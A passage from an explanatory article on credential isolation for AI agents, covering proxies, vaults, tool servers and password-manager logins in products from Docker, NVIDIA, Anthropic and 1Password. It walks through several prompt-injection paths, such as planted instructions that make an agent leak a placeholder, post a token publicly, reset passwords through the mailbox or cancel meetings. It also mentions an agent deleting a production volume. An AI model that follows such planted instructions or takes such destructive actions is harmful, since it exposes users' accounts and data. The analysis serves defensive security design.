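The key can also leak without appearing in the model's answer. *Under the hood* (2026), which explains the security design of GitHub's automated agent workflows, describes how an agent that can run commands might search configuration files, SSH keys, logs and the operating system's records of running programs. After a prompt injection, the agent could upload what it found or encode it in a public issue, pull request or comment. A filter that looks for the exact key would probably miss an encoded copy.

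Instructing a model not to reveal an API key makes disclosure less likely. Isolation keeps the key where neither the model nor any code it writes can reach it, so a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing it.

### What happens to a request

Suppose the agent needs Thursday's events from a calendar that accepts an API key. With a proxy, the request goes as follows:

1. The user stores the real key with the proxy and names the host that may receive it.
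2. The sandbox starts with an environment variable that contains a placeholder.
3. The agent's code reads the variable and puts the placeholder in its request.
4. The sandbox's network lets traffic out only through the proxy, so the request goes there.
5. The proxy decrypts the request and checks its destination against the hosts approved for this key.
6. If the host is approved, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
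7. The calendar's reply comes back through the proxy to the agent.

The request leaves the sandbox in this form:

```
GET /v1/events?day=thursday HTTP/1.1
Host: api.calendar.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-4821
```

The calendar receives this:

```
GET /v1/events?day=thursday HTTP/1.1
Host: api.calendar.example
Authorization: Bearer the-real-calendar-key
```

The fifth step needs some preparation because HTTPS is designed to stop anything between the agent and the calendar from reading the request. The proxy has to end the sandbox's encrypted connection and open another to the calendar. Engineers call this terminating TLS, after the encryption protocol that HTTPS uses. The sandbox would normally reject the proxy as an impostor, so the operator installs the proxy's certificate authority (CA) certificate in the sandbox, which makes it accept the proxy's own certificates for other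 companies' hosts. Without this step, according to Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code securely, the proxy can only relay encrypted data it can't read, so it cannot add a key.

Decryption also makes the destination check more reliable. If a proxy leaves the traffic encrypted, it has to rely on the host name the program gives when it connects. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may use "domain fronting", in which it names an approved host when it connects but requests a different one inside the encrypted connection.

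The fourth step can fail because some programs ignore the standard proxy settings. Anthropic's example is the fetch function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, which ignores them by default. If the proxy is the only way out of the sandbox, such a program cannot connect, so the task fails without leaking anything. The operator can fix this by redirecting the traffic at the network level.

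### A tool server that holds the key

The key can also stay with a tool server outside the sandbox. The agent calls a tool such as "move event", and the server checks the inputs, adds the key and sends the request to the calendar. This needs no decryption, because the server makes the request itself. Anthropic's guide describes a Git version in which the agent sends its commands to a tool server, and a proxy on the host adds the login before contacting the remote repository.

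A plain credential proxy and a tool server differ mainly in which requests the agent can make. Through the proxy, the agent can send any request to the approved host, including ones the user never considered, while a tool server exposes only the operations its developer wrote. If those are "list events" and "move event", an agent that follows a planted instruction to share the whole calendar has no tool for doing so. That protection disappears if the developer adds a general "send any request" tool, or keeps both the server and the key inside the sandbox.

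In GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent has read-only access and requests GitHub operations. A separate program with its own permissions then carries them out, within configured limits.

A proxy is more convenient than a tool server when the agent needs to use many existing programs. Command-line tools can already read a key from an environment variable, and most work unchanged with a placeholder. With a tool server, someone has to write and maintain a tool for each operation.

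### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in isolated environments on the user's computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. For services that Docker supports directly, such as GitHub and OpenAI, the proxy replaces whatever the agent put in the authentication header with the real key. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable for the key contains "proxy-managed", so a program that checks for a key finds a value.

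The proxy normally takes the real key from the operating system's encrypted storage, or from 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager when a request needs it. A key for one of these services is available to all the user's sandboxes by default, but the user can restrict it to one sandbox if only one agent needs it.

Docker also has an experimental feature called custom secrets for other services. The user chooses the hosts, the environment variable and the request headers, and the proxy replaces the placeholder only in those headers on requests to those hosts.

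### NVIDIA OpenShell: environment variables or not?

NVIDIA's descriptions of OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, seem to conflict. NVIDIA's promotional page *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (March 2026) says the agent receives credentials as environment variables, yet the agent's code never handles the real keys. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (June 2026) says the keys are not in environment variables that the agent can read directly.

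The technical documentation resolves most of this. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that the agent does receive environment variables, but that they contain placeholders. The path then depends on what the agent is contacting:

- For an outside service such as GitHub, the agent puts the placeholder in its request and the proxy replaces it with the real key.
- For a language model, the agent can send its request to an internal address, inference.local. A router there removes any credential the agent supplied and adds the real one, so the agent does not need even a placeholder.

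The real key should not be in the agent's environment in either case. The March page is misleading because it leaves out the word "placeholder". The June page's title and summary claim that agents never see real keys, but its closing takeaway limits this to keys used "during managed inference traffic".

OpenShell can replace the placeholder only in traffic it decrypts. In other traffic, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged, and the service rejects it. If the proxy detects a placeholder it cannot resolve, it blocks the request with a 500 error, which keeps the placeholder out of other companies' logs.

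### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic moved to this design after starting with a simpler one for Managed Agents, its service for running agents for other companies. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering account from April 2026, explains that the first version kept the credentials in the same container as the agent's software, its session log and the code it generated. A prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". An attacker could have used the tokens found there to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

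Anthropic considered tokens with narrower permissions but did not want to rely on them alone. Choosing a safe scope means guessing what a model cannot do with a limited token, and Anthropic expects such guesses to fail as models improve. This is a fair reason to keep tokens out of the agent's reach, but it also applies to a token behind a proxy, since a capable model can find equally inventive uses for the access even if it never sees the token.

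For most outside tools, the company keeps OAuth tokens in a vault, out of the agent's reach. Claude calls a tool through a proxy, which uses a token for the session to look up the right credential and then contacts the service. The software that runs the agent loop never handles the credential either.

For Git, Anthropic uses a repository's token to copy the repository into the sandbox and "wire it into the local git remote", so that Claude can push and pull code without handling the token. Git often stores a remote's address, including any token in it, in a file inside the project. If Anthropic used that method, code in the sandbox could read the token. Anthropic may well use a safer method, but the account does not describe one.

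In June 2026, Anthropic added placeholders for command-line tools (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, uses them to let its agents upload files through Notion's command-line tool without receiving the API token. A company can also replace a key in the vault, and running sessions pick up the new one.

The three products treat a placeholder differently:

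| | Docker custom secrets | NVIDIA OpenShell | Anthropic vaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the proxy inserts the key | Chosen request headers | Headers and web addresses; request bodies if a policy allows it | Headers and bodies, unless the developer limits it |
| Which hosts can receive it | Those the user lists | Those the network policy allows | Those the developer lists, or all that the network policy allows |
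| What happens to a placeholder in the wrong place | It goes out unchanged | The proxy blocks a request it cannot resolve | It goes out unchanged |
| Does the proxy remove secrets from replies? | Yes, if it recognises them | No | No |

These descriptions come from the companies themselves. They are good evidence of the intended design, but not of how well each product resists an attack.

### How Corvic tested its own vault

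Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI ran one of the few published tests of such a system, on their company's own product, Corvic Security Vault. They start from a chain of five stages by which a key leads to harm:

1. Introduction: someone puts a reusable secret in a prompt, a file or a tool's settings.
2. Propagation: the system copies it into other places, such as logs and memory.
3. Trigger: a prompt injection, a malicious tool reply or an ordinary model error causes the agent to disclose or misuse it.
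4. Execution: the service accepts the key and carries out the request.
5. Persistence: whoever has a copy keeps using it outside the agent.

They argue that a vault can eliminate the first two stages, because a secret that never reaches the model or its sandbox cannot be copied from there. They say a vault does not solve the fourth, since the service will still accept a harmful request, and that it does not solve persistence either. But a thief who cannot obtain the key also cannot reuse it, so they presumably mean that a vault does not shorten the life of a key that leaks some other way.

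On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments inside Corvic's sandbox. In each, the code had access to one "connector", a stored link between a credential and a service. One connector was for GitHub and the other for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The researchers wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance. These were the main ones:

| What the code tried | What happened |
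|---|---|
| Request the user's account details from GitHub without supplying a key | GitHub accepted the request, so the vault had added the key |
| Search the environment variables | None of the 20 variables appeared to contain a secret |
| Look in 12 common locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Inspect its own GitHub request before sending it | The request contained no authentication header |
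| Contact three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive | None of the replies contained a credential |
| Contact OpenAI's API, which had no connector | OpenAI answered that authentication was missing |
| Ask Google's and Amazon's internal addresses for the machine's own cloud credentials | Neither replied within six seconds |

All 16 counted probes gave the results the researchers expected, but the FRED connector did not work. Corvic had stored the key for use in an authentication header, while FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED returned a missing-key error. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so they left this failure out of the 16 and described it as a functional failure with a secure outcome.

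The failure also weakens the FRED experiment a little. The researchers wanted a successful request in each experiment, to show that a clean result wasn't caused by the sandbox having no network. FRED's reply shows that the network worked, but not that the vault had a usable key to protect, so the GitHub experiment is better evidence.

These are the researchers' risk scores (likelihood times impact) for all eight threats, out of a possible 25:

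| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores only rank the threats, so a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that the vault halves the risk of prompt injection. The researchers did not test prompt injection, because their probes were fixed pieces of code rather than attempts to mislead a model. They name a standard prompt-injection benchmark as the most useful next test.

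The paper has other substantial limits. A vendor tested its own product in its own account, using a small set of probes it chose, and did not repeat them to see whether the results varied. The search for secrets relied on known patterns, so it could have missed a key in an unfamiliar format. The researchers also did not verify how Corvic encrypts its stored keys or separates one customer from another.

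The experiments still show that the basic mechanism can work. Code in the sandbox used a GitHub account without finding the key in any of the places it searched. The experiments cannot show how well the product would resist a determined attacker, who would have more than 16 attempts and would choose them after seeing which ones failed.

### When the proxy sends the key to the wrong place

A proxy protects a key only if it strictly limits which hosts can receive it. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction that gets the agent to send its placeholder to the attacker's server. The attacker receives only the placeholder unless the proxy's list of allowed hosts is loose enough to include that server. In that case, the proxy substitutes the real key and sends it to the attacker, even though the key never entered the sandbox.

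A wildcard can easily make the list too loose. According to Anthropic's *Credentials*, the entry `*.example.com` covers every subdomain of example.com. That is convenient if the company that owns the domain runs all of them, but if it lets customers publish pages on their own subdomains, an attacker could create one and receive the key there.

Anthropic also offers an "unrestricted" setting, in which the proxy inserts the key for any host that the sandbox's network policy permits. Pluto Security reported in a mid-2026 review that the network in Managed Agents was unrestricted by default. With both unrestricted, the proxy would give the key to any host the agent contacted. Anthropic strongly recommends listing the hosts that may receive the key.

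OpenShell had a related gap in May 2026. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* lists a rule tying each credential to particular hosts as a planned feature. Without that rule, the network policy limited which hosts the agent could contact, but not which credentials could go to each. It appears that an agent with access to both GitHub and a less trustworthy service could therefore have sent its GitHub placeholder to the second service, and the proxy would have replaced it with the real credential.

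A proxy that fills in placeholders anywhere in a request can leak a key even when the request goes to the right host. For example, a planted instruction might tell an agent that is allowed to contact GitHub to post its placeholder as a comment on a public issue. The comment's text is in the request body, so if the proxy replaces placeholders there, it will publish the user's token.

Limiting the replacement to headers prevents this. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* recommends that setting for most services because request bodies often include material the agent is working with, but if a developer omits the setting, the replacement applies to both headers and bodies. Docker seems to have tightened its rule. In May 2026, Docker's *Credentials* said the proxy inserted custom secrets anywhere in traffic to the approved domain, while the later documentation limits them to headers.

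Some services make body replacement necessary. For example, the search service Tavily can take its key in the request body, so NVIDIA turns on body replacement for it in NemoClaw, a related product. NVIDIA also advises using a separate key with few permissions.

A redirect, in which a service tells the program to try another address, creates a subtler risk. If the program in the sandbox follows the redirect, its new request contains only the placeholder, and the proxy checks the new host. But a proxy that follows the redirect itself, after adding the key, could send the key to a host the user never approved. Kenney and colleagues recommend preventing this, but they did not test their own product against redirects or DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes which server a host name points to after a program has checked the name. A proxy that verifies the server's certificate should catch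 most cases of rebinding.

### When the reply contains a secret

The proxy also passes replies back to the sandbox, and a reply can contain the key. A badly designed service might repeat the request's headers in an error message, which would put the real key into the agent's context. Corvic's echo probes did not test for this, because the echo services had no connector and so never received the key.

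When Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret into a request, it searches the reply for the same value, including versions in several common encodings, and masks it. Docker says this cannot guarantee secrecy, because a service could split the secret across several fields, and the proxy does not inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous communication. If the proxy cannot read a reply's encoding, it returns an error instead.

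Masking does not help with a secret the proxy doesn't already have. Many services accept a long-lived key and issue a short-lived access token in return. Anthropic warns that if a program in the sandbox makes that exchange, the new token arrives there in readable form. It advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the new token in the vault. Docker's proxy can handle some OAuth exchanges and give the sandbox a placeholder instead of the new token, but a setting called "passthrough" turns this off.

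An attacker could use the same route deliberately. If the service lets a program create new API keys, the attacker can plant an instruction for the agent to create one, read it in the service's reply and send it out. The attacker would then have a key, even though the original remained hidden.

The user can also put a credential in the sandbox by signing in there. Docker warns that in its cloud sandboxes, an agent's interactive sign-in may save credentials to files, which can then end up in templates and snapshots of the sandbox.

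### When the service wants a signature

Placeholders work only if the program sends the key itself. Some services instead require the program to use the key to sign each request. In simplified form, the program calculates

s = HMAC(k, m),

where k is the key, m is the request, and HMAC is a function that turns the two into a short code. The program sends s, and the service performs the same calculation to check it.

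A program in the sandbox has only the placeholder p, so it calculates HMAC(p, m), which does not match the signature made with the real key. The proxy cannot fix this by substituting the real key, because p does not appear in the result. Anthropic gives SigV4, Amazon's signing method, as an example of a system that fails in this way. AWS lists SigV4 as the primary way to sign in to the version of Anthropic's platform that runs on Amazon's cloud. That platform also accepts an API key, which avoids the problem.

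A program may also check the key's format at startup and reject the placeholder. Docker's custom secrets let the user choose a placeholder that looks like a real key.

Signing has to happen outside the sandbox. Docker already does this for SSH, a protocol developers use to reach servers and repositories. The private key stays on the user's computer, and programs in the sandbox can request a signature but cannot copy the key.

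Another option is to store no key. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes how Claude Tag, an agent service in public beta, can prove its identity to a customer's systems with a short-lived signed token. This works only with systems that accept such tokens.

### The proxy as a target

Moving keys out of many sandboxes usually means storing them in one place. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, the documentation for a proxy used with the Hermes agent, explains that someone who breaks into the sandbox gets only tokens that work behind the proxy. The proxy and the private key for its CA certificate then need protection. Anyone who stole that key could impersonate any website to the sandbox.

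A central store can fail, as the flaw in Smithery's hosted servers showed. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier case from June 2024, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications and advised affected customers to replace them. The intruder may not have taken or used every secret, but those customers all had to treat theirs as exposed.

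A proxy on the user's own computer avoids storing many customers' keys in one place, but it depends on that computer being secure. On Linux machines without a system keychain, Docker's software stores secrets in a file protected only by its permissions, so any program that can read the file can take the keys.

An agent might attack the proxy from inside the sandbox by rewriting a helper program, a small program that a user can tell the proxy to run to fetch a key. The proxy would run the agent's version outside the sandbox, where the keys are, so Docker advises keeping the program out of folders that the sandbox can write to.

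If a proxy logs requests after inserting the key, its logs will contain a readable copy of the key, which the proxy was supposed to prevent. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authentication headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses from the logs, while keeping the connector's name and whether the proxy allowed the request.

Despite these weaknesses, one well-protected store is probably easier to defend than keys scattered across many sandboxes. The owner can also replace a key in one place and check its use in one record. Someone with a single agent and a single key gains less from centralising and still has to maintain the proxy, so the trade-off is less clear for them.

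The user also has to get the key into the store without showing it to the model. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own machines. According to the project, the agent can request a key by name, and the user types the key into a masked prompt that saves it directly to the store. The agent is told that the key exists, but the key does not enter the chat.

### What a hidden key still allows

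The agent can still misuse any access the proxy gives it. If an attacker plants an instruction in an invitation and the agent follows it by cancelling Friday's meetings, the proxy adds the real key to those requests too, because the calendar is an approved host.

Anthropic's guide warns that the agent can also send data to any domain on the proxy's list, so data can leave through an approved service, as with the pull request in Willison's GitHub example.

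The proxy does limit how long an attacker has access. Someone who has only misled the agent loses access when the agent stops, unless they have already created their own.

The deletion of PocketOS's Railway volume illustrates that hiding a token from an agent doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do with it. If the company had kept its Railway token in a proxy and not let the agent's sandbox use it, the agent would have found no usable token. But if PocketOS had allowed that use, perhaps so that the agent could manage web domains, the agent could have sent the same deletion request with a placeholder. The proxy would have added the token, and Railway would have deleted the volume, unless the proxy also limited which operations the agent could perform.

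## How can an agent be signed in to a website without seeing the password?

A credential proxy can keep an API key from an agent because the key only has to appear in the request that leaves the sandbox. Most websites, however, require a password to be entered in a form on the page. A browser agent works by reading pages, so the password has to be, at least briefly, somewhere the agent can read it.

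*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), a paper on protecting logins from theft inside the browser, divides password autofill into seven steps. The user opens a login page, the password manager offers the passwords saved for that domain, and the user picks one. The manager then writes the password into the form, which puts it in the page's underlying structure. The user submits the form, and the browser builds a request and sends the password to the website.

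A browser agent may be able to read the password from the fourth step until the sign-in form is gone, even though the page displays it as dots. Claude in Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode both did so in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

1Password puts the real password in the page and keeps the agent from reading the page while the password is there. A browser could instead copy the proxy's method, filling in a placeholder and swapping in the real password as it builds the request. That would fail on any website whose scripts process the password before sending it, much as placeholders fail when a service requires a signature.

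### Four ways to log in

The user can type the password into the chat. Wang (2025) says in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* that people do this so that the agent doesn't stop halfway through a task. She is 1Password's chief technology officer and was announcing a product that makes this unnecessary, but her claim is plausible. The password then ends up in the same places as a pasted API key, and it usually gives access to the whole account. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords or security codes into the conversation.

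The user can also take over the browser to log in and then hand it back to the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how this worked in a product the company has since retired. The agent paused at the login page, and OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user was in control. OpenAI kept screenshots from the rest of the task until the user deleted the chat, and for up to 90 days after that.

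OpenAI's current cloud browser handles most logins with a separate form. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request and the page for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the address and a preview. OpenAI says the model can't see a username or password entered there. Users can still take over the browser if ChatGPT gets stuck, but the current guide doesn't include the old promise about screenshots for that case, so the form is the safer place for a password.

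Other companies offer something similar. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a "Take over task" button and another that returns the task to Gemini. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, a guide to the browser inside Anthropic's desktop app, says users can sign in to sites as they go, but does not say whether Claude stops reading the page while they type.

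With an inherited session, the user is already signed in, so nobody enters a password. Claude in Chrome works this way, and the Cowork browser can import cookies from another browser. Every site on the import list is selected by default. Banks, mailboxes and sign-in providers (accounts people use to log in elsewhere) are labeled and listed first, but the user has to deselect them to leave them out. This default is odd, because Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome or the Cowork browser for financial accounts or medical information.

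The last method is to let a password manager fill the form.

| Method | Who can read the password | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user types it into the chat | The model, its provider and anyone who can read the saved conversation | The password in the conversation, and a signed-in session |
| The user takes over the browser or uses a secure form | The user, the website and whoever runs the browser | A signed-in session |
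| The agent inherits a session | Nobody new, since nobody enters it | The session, perhaps now in two browsers |
| A password manager fills the form | The password manager, the page and the website | A signed-in session, and perhaps permission to log in again |

All four methods leave the agent with a session cookie. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that this cookie bypasses the second factor as well as the password. Hiding the password still matters, because a stolen password can still work after the session ends and may also work on other websites where the user has reused it.

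### 1Password for Claude, step by step

1Password and Anthropic launched 1Password for Claude on 16 July 2026. It runs on Macs and needs both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta. According to 1Password, a login goes as follows:

1. **Pairing.** The Claude desktop app asks to connect to the 1Password desktop app. 1Password uses the operating system's code-signing checks to confirm that the program is on its list of partners and comes from Anthropic's verified Apple developer account. The user approves the connection once.
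2. **Session identity.** Each time Claude starts a new agent session, 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session. Every later request must prove possession of those keys, and one session cannot use a login that the user approved for another.
3. **Approval.** Claude names the website and can add a short reason. 1Password shows a prompt with a matching login, which the user can approve, replace or refuse.
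4. **Delivery.** The desktop app encrypts the login and sends it to 1Password's browser extension. The program that relays the message can't read it, and the extension keeps the login encrypted in memory, never on disk.
5. **Filling.** Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login, but only if the page matches a website saved with that login.
6. **Submission.** 1Password submits the form and checks that the submission happened. Claude starts reading again after the password has left the page.
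7. **Clearing.** If the submission fails, 1Password erases everything it filled in before it tells Claude.

Claude receives the login's title, username and saved websites, and learns whether each sign-in attempt succeeded. If the user asks Claude to move Thursday's meeting, its context might include the fact that it used the login called "Work calendar", but not the password.

The matching rule in the fifth step is probably the strongest protection against fake login pages, because the extension compares the page's address with a saved one, whereas a person or a model judges the page largely by its appearance. *LoginTrap* (2026), a paper on phishing attacks against web agents, cites earlier research in which automatic filling exposed passwords without any action by the user and browsers entered form data into hidden fields. 1Password's prompt addresses the first problem because the extension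 fills nothing until the user agrees.

The prompt is less useful against an agent that has already followed a planted instruction. 1Password treats the reason Claude gives for its request as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text, so it can't imitate 1Password's interface. But a misled agent could ask for the calendar login and truthfully say it needs to open the calendar. The user would see an ordinary request for the right website and have no way to tell that the agent was about to cancel Friday's meetings.

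Claude's pause also seems to depend on Anthropic's software working as agreed. 1Password controls when it fills in and erases the password, but Claude's extension has to stop reading.

### Agentic Mode and the nine-hour limit

An agent controlling a browser might try to use the password manager's buttons, for example by clicking 1Password's suggestion to fill in a login. 1Password's Agentic Mode prevents this by removing the extension's suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the page while the agent is in control. It turns on automatically, even for users who have never connected 1Password to Claude. According to *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026), it also supports some other agents.

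1Password's pages differ on how far Agentic Mode locks the browser extension. According to the security page, the mode applies only to the tab that the agent controls, but according to the set-up guide, users can't use the extension or sign in to other websites with it until they close Claude's group of tabs. Someone who wants to use 1Password to log in to their bank while Claude works may therefore have to stop the task.

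The extension deletes an approved login when Claude signals that the task is complete or when the browser closes. If neither happens, it deletes the login after nine hours. This limit covers tasks that hang and agents that never send the signal. Until the login is deleted, the same session could apparently use it again on a matching page.

The limit doesn't affect the website's cookies. A calendar site that keeps people signed in for a month will still be accessible long after 1Password has deleted its copy of the login. If Claude returns the next day, it won't see a login page, so 1Password won't need to show a prompt. The same is true of every other website where the user was already signed in.

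### The risks that 1Password accepts

1Password lists four risks that its design does not remove:

- An attacker who can run programs on the Mac as the user or as an administrator may be able to interfere with the protections.
- After pairing, 1Password trusts the Claude app to identify its own sessions. If someone compromised the app, it could send false requests, though each would still need the user's approval.
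- Once 1Password has submitted the form, the website has the password, and so does any script running on the login page.
- Once Claude is signed in, 1Password no longer controls what it does.

The third risk is the same when a person logs in, except that an agent might see the password if a badly built website displays it on the next page or puts it in the web address. Claude would be reading the browser again by then, and 1Password's account doesn't describe any way to stop it from seeing the password there.

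The most important limit for everyday use is that 1Password's guarantees cover only how it stores, delivers and fills in the login. Claude's behaviour in the account is left to Anthropic's safeguards. Cohen and Culea give the example of a business owner who asks Claude for a revenue summary from Stripe, a payment service. Claude needs to read only a few figures, but the session may also let it issue refunds or change where the money goes. Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* recommends starting with a narrow task on a low-risk account, which is sensible because neither company promises to limit the session.

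### Has anyone independent tested the design?

No independent test of 1Password for Claude appears to have been published by late November 2026. 1Password's security page mentions no outside audit. Anthropic's guide matches that page on the main points, but Anthropic is a partner in the product. Reporters have described the design without trying to break it.

Researchers have found flaws in 1Password's extension, but their reports provide little evidence about whether Claude's pause works. Zenity Labs' attack on Comet and 1Password came before this integration and used a different agent. Guy Fischman, an outside researcher, later reported a flaw in the extension's automatic sign-in to 1Password's own website. 1Password says the extension gives authentication details to the page that completes that sign-in, and accepts such requests only from a fixed list of the company's own hosts. It advises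 customers to keep the extension up to date.

A useful test would give Claude a login for a website that researchers control and have set up to mishandle the password. The page might be slow to reject the password, copy it into another box or repeat it after the login. The researchers could then search everything sent to the model for the password.

1Password also suffered a breach that November. Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026) reports that an attacker used an employee's GitHub account to copy source code and push malicious code to the company's backend services, and that the malicious code downloaded customer records. 1Password says the attacker could not reach the contents of any vault or the keys that protect them. That is plausible, because the company does not hold its customers' passwords or Secret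 Keys, and with 1Password for Claude the login passes between programs on the user's own Mac. But this is the company's account of its own breach, and the attacker can now search some of its source code for weaknesses.

### Google Password Manager and other agents

Chrome's agent can log in to websites with passwords saved in Google Password Manager. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes on behalf of Chrome's security team that the agent asks the user before such a login and that the model "does not have direct access to stored passwords".

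This statement is narrower than 1Password's because it covers the password in storage but not while it is in the page. Parker doesn't mention pausing the agent's reading of the page or clearing the password after a failed login, though Chrome may have similar protections. Gemini failed to read a masked password box in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, which is reassuring, but those tests did not involve Google Password Manager.

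The two products also handle permission differently. 1Password requires a new approval for each Claude session. Chrome's settings list the websites where the user has allowed Gemini to log in automatically, and Google says the user can remove a site at any time. The list suggests that one approval can cover many later tasks. Users see fewer prompts and may read each one more carefully, but an agent that later follows a planted instruction could log in to a listed website without asking again. The permission may also matter outside the browser window, since Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use your Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use both signed-in accounts and saved passwords in Chrome if the user allows it.

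1Password promises an approval prompt for every Claude session, but it says that how often users have to approve access may vary between agents, so the rule may be looser for others. It announced 1Password for Agents on 22 October 2026. According to TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you*, Meta's Muse and Grok Bot were to get it within days, and ChatGPT Work was listed as coming soon.

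The browser can also run remotely. In 1Password's first version, which Wang announced in October 2025, it ran on computers operated by Browserbase, which hosts browsers for agents. An encrypted channel connected the user's device to a copy of the extension in that browser. The password was hidden from the model, but it still had to appear in a page on Browserbase's computers.

### What one-time codes and passkeys assume

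A website that asks for a one-time code wants evidence that the person logging in has something besides the password, usually a phone. With an authenticator app, the phone and the website share a secret key k, and both calculate

code = truncate(HMAC(k, ⌊t / 30⌋)),

where t is the time in seconds and "truncate" shortens the result to, typically, six digits. The code changes every 30 seconds. Any program that holds k can calculate it, so a correct code doesn't show that a person is present.

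1Password can store the secret key that generates a website's one-time codes alongside the password, and fill in both the password and the current code after a single approval. This is convenient, but both proofs then come from the same vault. The code still stops a thief who learned the password from a leak at the website, because the thief doesn't have the key. It gives no extra protection against someone who gets into the vault. The user's fingerprint on the approval prompt, rather than the code, shows that a person took part.

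A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key and sends the browser a random challenge. The user's device or password manager signs the challenge with the private key, usually after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the signature works only for that website and that login. Since no reusable secret appears in the page, passkeys would avoid most of the problems that password managers have to work around.

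1Password does not yet support passkeys in its Claude integration and warns that "Sign with Google" and similar logins may not work. The user can instead sign in with the passkey and then let the agent continue. Passkeys are designed for a person to be present at login and, like passwords, don't identify who uses the session afterwards.

### If the agent can read the mailbox

Many websites email a code or a sign-in link, on the assumption that only the account's owner reads the mailbox. An agent that handles the user's mail can open the link or copy the code, and the website will treat this as proof that the owner is signing in.

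Password resets extend the problem to accounts that the user never meant to involve. Let L be the accounts where the user has approved a login, and R the accounts that anyone with access to the mailbox can recover. An agent that can use a browser and read the mail can reach

L ∪ R.

An agent that can read a user's email can also reset the password of any account that sends reset links there, which for many people means most of their accounts. Suppose the user approves only the calendar login, which also opens their email, and a calendar invitation contains instructions to reset their password at an online shop. The agent requests the reset, opens the link in the email and sets a new password. 1Password doesn't prompt the user to approve this, because the agent never asked it for the shop login.

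OpenAI used a similar example to warn users of its now-retired agent. A user asks the agent to help find a restaurant, and a malicious comment on a web page directs it to take a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. In a similar attack involving Slack, Zenity's researchers used a script to read a sign-in code from the victim's inbox.

1Password's account recovery also relied partly on email. In the November breach, the attacker copied tokens from some customers' invitation and recovery emails. According to TechRadar's *1Password admits major data breach* (2026), a token was useless without either a company sign-in or a six-digit code sent to the customer's email address. To use a token that required the code, the attacker would therefore also have needed access to the customer's mailbox. 1Password says it has found no evidence that anyone used the tokens to take over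 an account.

The company has since replaced the six-digit code with one of ten letters and digits. If the letters are all of one case, this raises the number of possible codes from a million to 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which makes guessing impractical. But an agent with access to the inbox can read the longer code just as easily. Restricting the agent to read-only access to the mail would not help, because it only needs to read the code. An authenticator app or a passkey gives better protection if the website still requires it after a password reset and the agent can't use it without the user.

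## How can the access itself be made narrower?

An agent that never sees a password can still do everything the login allows. Narrowing its access means limiting the agent more closely to the few actions its task needs. The service can issue a credential with fewer permissions, or software outside the model can refuse some of the requests that the credential would allow.

### What a token can limit

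Besides its scopes and expiry time, an OAuth token can have an audience, which is the service that should accept it.

Scopes help most when the agent starts with few of them. A server that follows the Model Context Protocol can request more scopes later, so a user who only wants a summary never has to grant write access. But if the server's first reply specifies no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the client can't check that it does.

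Separate read and write credentials also help, because an agent usually encounters planted instructions while it is reading. If it reads with a read-only token, a planted instruction to cancel Friday's meetings fails with a 403 error. A separate program with write access can then make the one change the user wanted, much as GitHub's agent workflows do. A read-only token still lets the agent read private data, so it does little to prevent data theft if the agent can also send data out.

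The agent can also have its own account. The user can then share one calendar with it and keep their mailbox and recovery settings private. This can work even where a service has no suitable scopes, though the service may charge for the extra account. Permission to edit a shared calendar also usually includes permission to delete events. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) suggests a similar split between an assistant's work and personal credentials, so that services can refuse actions that mix the two.

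### Trading a broad token for a ten-minute one

A connector often holds one token that covers far more than the current errand. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade it for another. Suppose the user's existing token covers all their mail and calendars, and the agent only has to move Thursday's meeting. The connector sends the authorisation server a request with these fields, slightly shortened here:

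```
grant_type    = token-exchange
subject_token = (the user's existing token)
actor_token   = (a token that identifies the agent)
audience      = calendar-api
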